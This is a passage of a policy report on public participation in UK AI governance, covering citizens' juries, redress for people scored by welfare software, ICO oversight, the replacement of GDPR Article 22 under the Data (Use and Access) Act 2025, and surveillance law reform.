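Newer evidence supports the worry about governments that do not listen. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited public comments on the risks of AI. They concluded that policymakers lost much of what citizens said when turning the comments into policy. The findings show that collecting opinions is easier than using them, but they do not show that juries fail, because these were open calls for comment without the selection and deliberation of a jury.

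Wong, Morgan and colleagues (2025) note in *Key challenges for the participatory governance of AI in public administration* that although much has been written about the need to involve citizens, little is known about how democratic control of public-sector AI works in practice.

Support for the idea has nevertheless grown. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a day-long event with 99 people in spring 2026, which led to a report in favour of a citizens' assembly. The participants were stakeholders rather than a sample of the public, so the event is better evidence of interest in an assembly than of how one would perform. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) presents a white paper from July 2026 that calls for a "citizens' track" in the United Nations' discussions of AI.

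### Hintz's case for democratising governance

Hintz took the argument further in his 2025 commentary, a response to an article by Taylor, de Souza, Martin and López-Solano on how to govern the data behind AI. They examine institutions such as data trusts and data cooperatives, which manage data on behalf of a group of people. Hintz welcomes these institutions but thinks they leave too much unaddressed, because political and economic interests influence what governments use AI for. He also cites research on "smart cities" which found that residents can often choose only between technological options that others have already selected.

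He therefore wants "civic control, influence and accountability at every level", from the use of a particular system to the norms behind policy. This includes citizens' juries, community activism, civil society campaigns and social movements. He credits the last three with influencing decisions to continue or abandon government AI systems. This is a substantial shift from the guidebook, whose methods mostly depend on an invitation from the authorities, because campaigners can act without one and choose their own questions.

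The commentary explains why power should shift better than it explains who should receive it. Hintz concedes that juries usually fall short of giving citizens the final decision, but he does not say who should have it, or what should happen when a jury and an elected council disagree. Councillors can fairly point out that voters chose them and can remove them, which is not true of 18 people selected by a recruiter. A jury can reply that its members spent five days on a question that voters may never have heard of. One compromise would be to let a jury delay the purchase of a system until the council has debated the jury's objections and voted in public. The council would keep the final say, but officials could no longer introduce a system unnoticed.

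Ahead of its June 2026 conference, the Data Justice Lab announced a new guidebook, *Involving the public in AI governance*, which provides an overview for public-sector leaders. In introducing it, the Lab complained that residents still have little say in how their services become automated. Like the 2021 guidebook, it is written for people who already have the power to decide and are free to ignore it.

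## Redress, oversight and the reform of UK data protection law

A council's software can make mistakes about people even if the council has consulted a jury and debated its advice in public. Redress lets a person challenge a decision and have it corrected or be compensated for it. Hintz and his colleagues have described how redress fails in more detail than how a better system would work. Much of their evidence comes from campaigners who had tried to use the law on other people's behalf.

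### From a wrong decision to a remedy

Suppose software marks a claimant as a likely fraudster and an official stops the payments. To put this right, the claimant has to learn that software played a part, obtain the data it used, get a person to reconsider the case and, if that fails, complain to a regulator or go to court. UK law makes some provision for each step.

Data protection law requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that software makes alone, but not about scores that an official looks at before deciding. Even campaign groups have struggled to find out more. In their 2022 report, Hintz and colleagues describe how Big Brother Watch sent more than 1,000 freedom of information requests to over 400 local authorities and still could not get a comprehensive picture of the technology they used in welfare. MedConfidential, which campaigns on the privacy of health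 records, had to infer what Sunderland City Council was doing with a Palantir data platform using only "passing references" in council minutes.

A person who suspects that an organisation holds data on them can make a subject access request, and the organisation must then provide a copy, normally within a month. An interviewee from the Migrants' Rights Network told the researchers that these requests had helped migrants see how the Home Office used their data. Jen Persson, who founded the children's privacy group Defend Digital Me, asked the Department for Education for the data it held on her children. The department refused, so she sent more than 80 freedom of information requests, which revealed that it had shared pupils' personal data with newspapers and the Home Office. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom built a free tool that drafts access requests, but its interviewee thought people still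 had to be "quite privileged" to know and use their rights.

The right to demand human review applies only when no person has been meaningfully involved in the decision. In all six systems the Lab studied in 2018, managers said an official made the final decision, so the people scored probably would not have had this right.

Going to court is slow and expensive. MedConfidential's interviewee called human rights cases a last resort because they take about seven years. Some have moved faster, such as the case that a Dutch coalition of privacy groups, lawyers and trade unions brought in March 2018 over SyRI, a government system that assessed people's risk of committing welfare and tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life. The coalition relied on the European Convention on Human Rights rather than data protection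 law, so it did not have to show that software alone had made any decision.

Hintz and colleagues conclude that most of these strategies react to harm instead of preventing it. The interviewee from Defend Digital Me described information requests as "more about fixing something after the event". This matters in welfare because a tenant who wins back a stopped benefit may already have fallen behind on rent.

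### Regulators that prefer to advise

In 2020 the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, counted 30 British bodies that oversaw the use of data and operated independently or at arm's length from central government. Ten of them worked on data ethics. Hintz and colleagues interviewed staff at five such bodies, including the ICO and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. They found that oversight bodies tend to rely on guidance and ethical frameworks, in some cases because they have no enforcement powers.

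The ICO has that power, but its interviewee said it preferred to work alongside organisations and kept enforcement for "extreme cases". A sensible argument for this is that many councils in the Lab's research had no standards to follow, and a regulator can advise hundreds of them for the cost of a few investigations. But advice is less likely to work on an authority that expects to save money by ignoring it. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister, concluded in 2020 that guidance alone "does not provide a strong enough incentive to change behaviour".

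The ICO's record on complaints from campaigners is mixed. Amnesty International asked it to investigate the Gangs Matrix, a Metropolitan Police database of suspected gang members that contained a disproportionate number of young black men. The ICO found serious breaches of data protection law and issued an enforcement notice in 2018. The police then had to stop sharing the data with other organisations unless an individual agreement was in place.

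A complaint about online advertising went less well. In September 2018 the academic Michael Veale and Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group complained about how companies share people's browsing histories while auctioning advertising space. The ICO investigated and found that the companies had no practical control over where the information ended up. It paused the investigation in 2020 because of the pandemic and closed the complaint, then resumed investigating in January 2021 without reopening the complaint. Most benefit claimants could not produce evidence nearly as good as Veale and Killock's.

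Hintz and colleagues cite the researcher Perry Keller, who points out that people have a statutory right to complain to the ICO only about their own data. A resident who has never claimed a benefit but suspects that a council's fraud model is biased can still write to the ICO, but it may not take up the matter.

### Individual and collective remedies

An interviewee from Participation and the Practice of Rights, a human rights organisation in Northern Ireland, told the researchers that government departments often settle with people one by one. Each person gets a remedy and may stop campaigning, but the practice that caused the problem continues.

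Automated systems make this worse because the same error can affect thousands of people, each of whom loses too little to justify a lawsuit. Bias can also be impossible to detect from one person's file. For example, a woman who obtains her own fraud score cannot tell from it whether the software gives higher scores to everyone in her neighbourhood.

Article 80 of the GDPR offers a partial answer. Its first paragraph lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them. The second lets countries allow such organisations to bring cases without anyone's authorisation, so that an organisation could challenge a whole system. The UK left the second option out of its Data Protection Act 2018 but promised a review, which received 345 submissions. According to the Open Rights Group, the vast majority supported adopting the option. The government decided against it in early 2021.

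The Supreme Court made collective claims harder still that November. It blocked consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd's claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users because he had not shown what damage each had suffered.

Campaigners have had more success with judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. In 2018 the Open Rights Group and the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, challenged a rule that let the government withhold people's data for the sake of immigration control. They raised £40,000 from the public and won in the Court of Appeal in May 2021. The Migrants' Rights Network, represented by Liberty, sued over an agreement that gave the Home Office access to NHS patient data. That case ended without a ruling, but the government suspended most of the agreement in May 2018.

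Collective action can also take place outside the courts. Parents, teachers and campaign groups encouraged families to withhold children's nationality from the school census, and by December 2017 schools had failed to obtain it for 22.5 per cent of pupils.

The Lab's academic work now includes the case for thinking collectively. *Collectivity in data governance and data justice* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a journal issue that puts collectivity at the centre of debates about both subjects. The article sets out a research agenda rather than a specific proposal for class actions. Their 2022 report comes closer to policy, but its call for "more collective approaches" is mostly a summary of what interviewees wanted.

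Collective remedies raise the question of who speaks for the people affected. Hintz and colleagues cite an inquiry in which 59 per cent of charities said their boards did not represent the communities they serve. They also found a divide between digital rights groups and those that work on welfare or migration. A privacy group could win a case against a benefit system on grounds that mean little to claimants. A court could reduce this risk by requiring evidence that the group had consulted claimants before suing.

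### How the UK replaced Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, which was carried into UK law, restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. A decision is significant if it has legal effects, such as the refusal of a benefit, or effects of similar importance. The original wording allowed such decisions only if they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

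In 2021 a government taskforce on regulation recommended removing Article 22. The idea appeared that September in the consultation *Data: a new direction*, which the non-profit Open Data Institute describes as a plan for a "pro-growth and trusted data regime" after Brexit. The government argued that human review might become impractical or disproportionate as automation spread. Most people who responded on this point opposed removal, often because they saw human review as a vital safeguard. In its June 2022 response, the government dropped the idea but said it would change Article 22 from a general ban into a right to specific safeguards.

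Two versions of a Data Protection and Digital Information Bill followed, in July 2022 and March 2023. The technology trade association techUK welcomed the second because it would give companies more legal confidence to develop AI. This argument has some merit. A ban with exceptions restricts software that approves a claim in minutes much as it restricts software that refuses one, and an organisation unsure whether an exception applies may keep a slow manual process that also makes mistakes.

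Public Law Project's *Evidence submission on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (No. 2)* (2023) made the opposing case, warning of serious consequences for people's rights to privacy and to protection from discrimination. The charity also objected to a new test that would let organisations refuse "vexatious or excessive" requests for data. A further objection is that the old rule made organisations justify automation before using it, whereas safeguards depend largely on people noticing a problem and complaining afterwards. The Lab's research suggests that many people would not reach the point of complaining.

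The bill failed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The new Labour government revived most of the bill's changes to automated decisions in its Data (Use and Access) Act but left out the "vexatious" test. The Act received royal assent on 19 June 2025, and the UK government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025* set out four main stages for bringing it into force.

The rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D replace Article 22 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The general ban now applies only to decisions that use special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. On 31 March 2026, the ICO began consulting on guidance to the new rules.

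The Act also changed other steps towards redress. Since June 2025, organisations have only had to make a reasonable and proportionate search when someone asks for their data, a limit that courts had already recognised. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists expanded enforcement powers for the ICO and a complaints regime that started on 19 June 2026. Under that regime, organisations must make complaining easy and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. This gives claimants a clearer place to start, though the organisation they are complaining about considers the complaint first.

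### A benefit refused by software

In a hypothetical case, software refuses a claim for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, because it wrongly calculates that the applicant has too much in savings. No official looks at the case.

| | Before 5 February 2026 | Since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can software refuse the claim alone? | Only under an exception, such as a law that authorises it | Yes, with safeguards; if it uses special category data, only with explicit consent or under stricter legal conditions |
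| What must the department tell the applicant? | In writing, that software alone made the decision | Information about the decision |
| What can the applicant demand? | Reconsideration, or a new decision that software does not make alone | A chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| What if an official refuses the claim after seeing a score? | Article 22 gives no right to review | The new articles give none either, if the official's involvement was meaningful |

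The Act's shift from a ban to permission changes less for this applicant than it might seem. The Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions for the department, so the exception for decisions authorised by law probably applied. In earlier guidance, the ICO had also accepted that a public body could sometimes rely on a general legal power. Under benefits law, the applicant can still ask the department to reconsider, then appeal to an independent tribunal, which can replace the decision.

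The difference is greater for private organisations. The employment law firm Littler says the reform makes it "significantly easier" for employers to automate internal decisions in the UK than in the EU.

The last row of the table matters most for the systems the Lab studied. If an official nearly always follows the software, the applicant could argue that there was no meaningful human involvement. The Act helps the applicant a little, because anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. But the applicant would need to know how officials treat the scores, which even the Lab's researchers could not measure from inside the organisations. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

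In December 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. UK courts do not have to follow that ruling, but a similar rule in Britain would bring more citizen scoring under the law on automated decisions.

### The Lab's part in the debate

Neither Hintz nor the Lab appears to have published a response to the 2021 consultation or to the bills that followed, but the Act can be compared with their earlier proposals. On automated decisions, it moves away from the legal limits on data use proposed in the 2018 report, except where special category data is involved. Where software makes a decision alone, the new safeguards partly address the lack of redress criticised in the 2022 report. They do little where a score informs an official's decision. The Act also does not adopt the second option in Article 80,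 so most challenges will still begin with an individual.

The Lab contributed to an international inquiry. Cardiff University's *Digital welfare in the UK* (2018) describes a meeting at which frontline workers and organisations concerned with poverty spoke to Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights. They told him that people who could not get Universal Credit were turning to payday loans, and feared that agencies might use data about visits to food banks against them. Redden called for the debate to go beyond privacy to discrimination, accountability and oversight. The account names her and Dencik as representatives of the Lab but does not mention Hintz.

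Alston came to similar conclusions. Digital Watch's *UN Rapporteur on poverty and human rights calls for more transparency* reports that he considered the lack of transparency a major problem with the government's new technologies and wanted the public to know more about automated systems. He took evidence across the UK, so his agreement with the Lab does not show that the meeting changed his mind.

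Hintz's colleagues at the Lab have looked beyond data protection law. In *Advancing Data Justice in the Wellbeing of Future Generations (Wales) Act*, Brand and Dencik explored whether the 2015 Act could support data justice, including through public procurement. That approach could influence a system before it harms anyone.

### Surveillance law after Snowden

Hintz had studied an earlier reform, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, much more closely. The Act brought the surveillance powers of the police and intelligence agencies into one law, including bulk collection of communications data and hacking of devices. *Enabling Digital Citizenship* (Hintz and Brown, 2017) draws on interviews with 13 people involved in the debate, from peers and campaigners to a retired intelligence official. Many welcomed a law that finally stated these powers openly. But Hintz and Brown concluded that the law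 had preserved or even expanded surveillance, although most public submissions had criticised the plans.

They attribute this largely to unequal access. The Home Office, which is responsible for domestic security, ran the process, and the security agencies had easier access to the people drafting the law than companies or campaigners did. According to one interviewee, the National Crime Agency suggested the requirement to retain data for a year. The requirement survived heavy criticism from most other participants.

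In *The politics of surveillance policy*, Hintz and Dencik (2016) list that access among eight influences on the law, including court rulings, technical standards, media coverage and public opinion. They found that court cases forced the government to act but did not determine what it did. In 2014, for example, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive on retaining communications data, and the government passed emergency legislation that kept the directive's main provisions.

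These studies mostly explain how policy came about, and their proposals for oversight come from the people interviewed. Several wanted judges, supported by technical experts, to review surveillance requests, and an official from an oversight body suggested including civil society perspectives. Hintz and Brown noted that the new commission would include judges but fell short of these broader ideas. In *Surveillance, the Investigatory Powers Bill, and academic freedoms* (2016), Hintz himself objected that a senior officer could approve their own organisation's access to people's internet connection records without a judge.

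Since 2019 an independent office has approved most requests of this kind. The change followed a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case that two MPs, David Davis and Tom Watson, brought against the emergency legislation.
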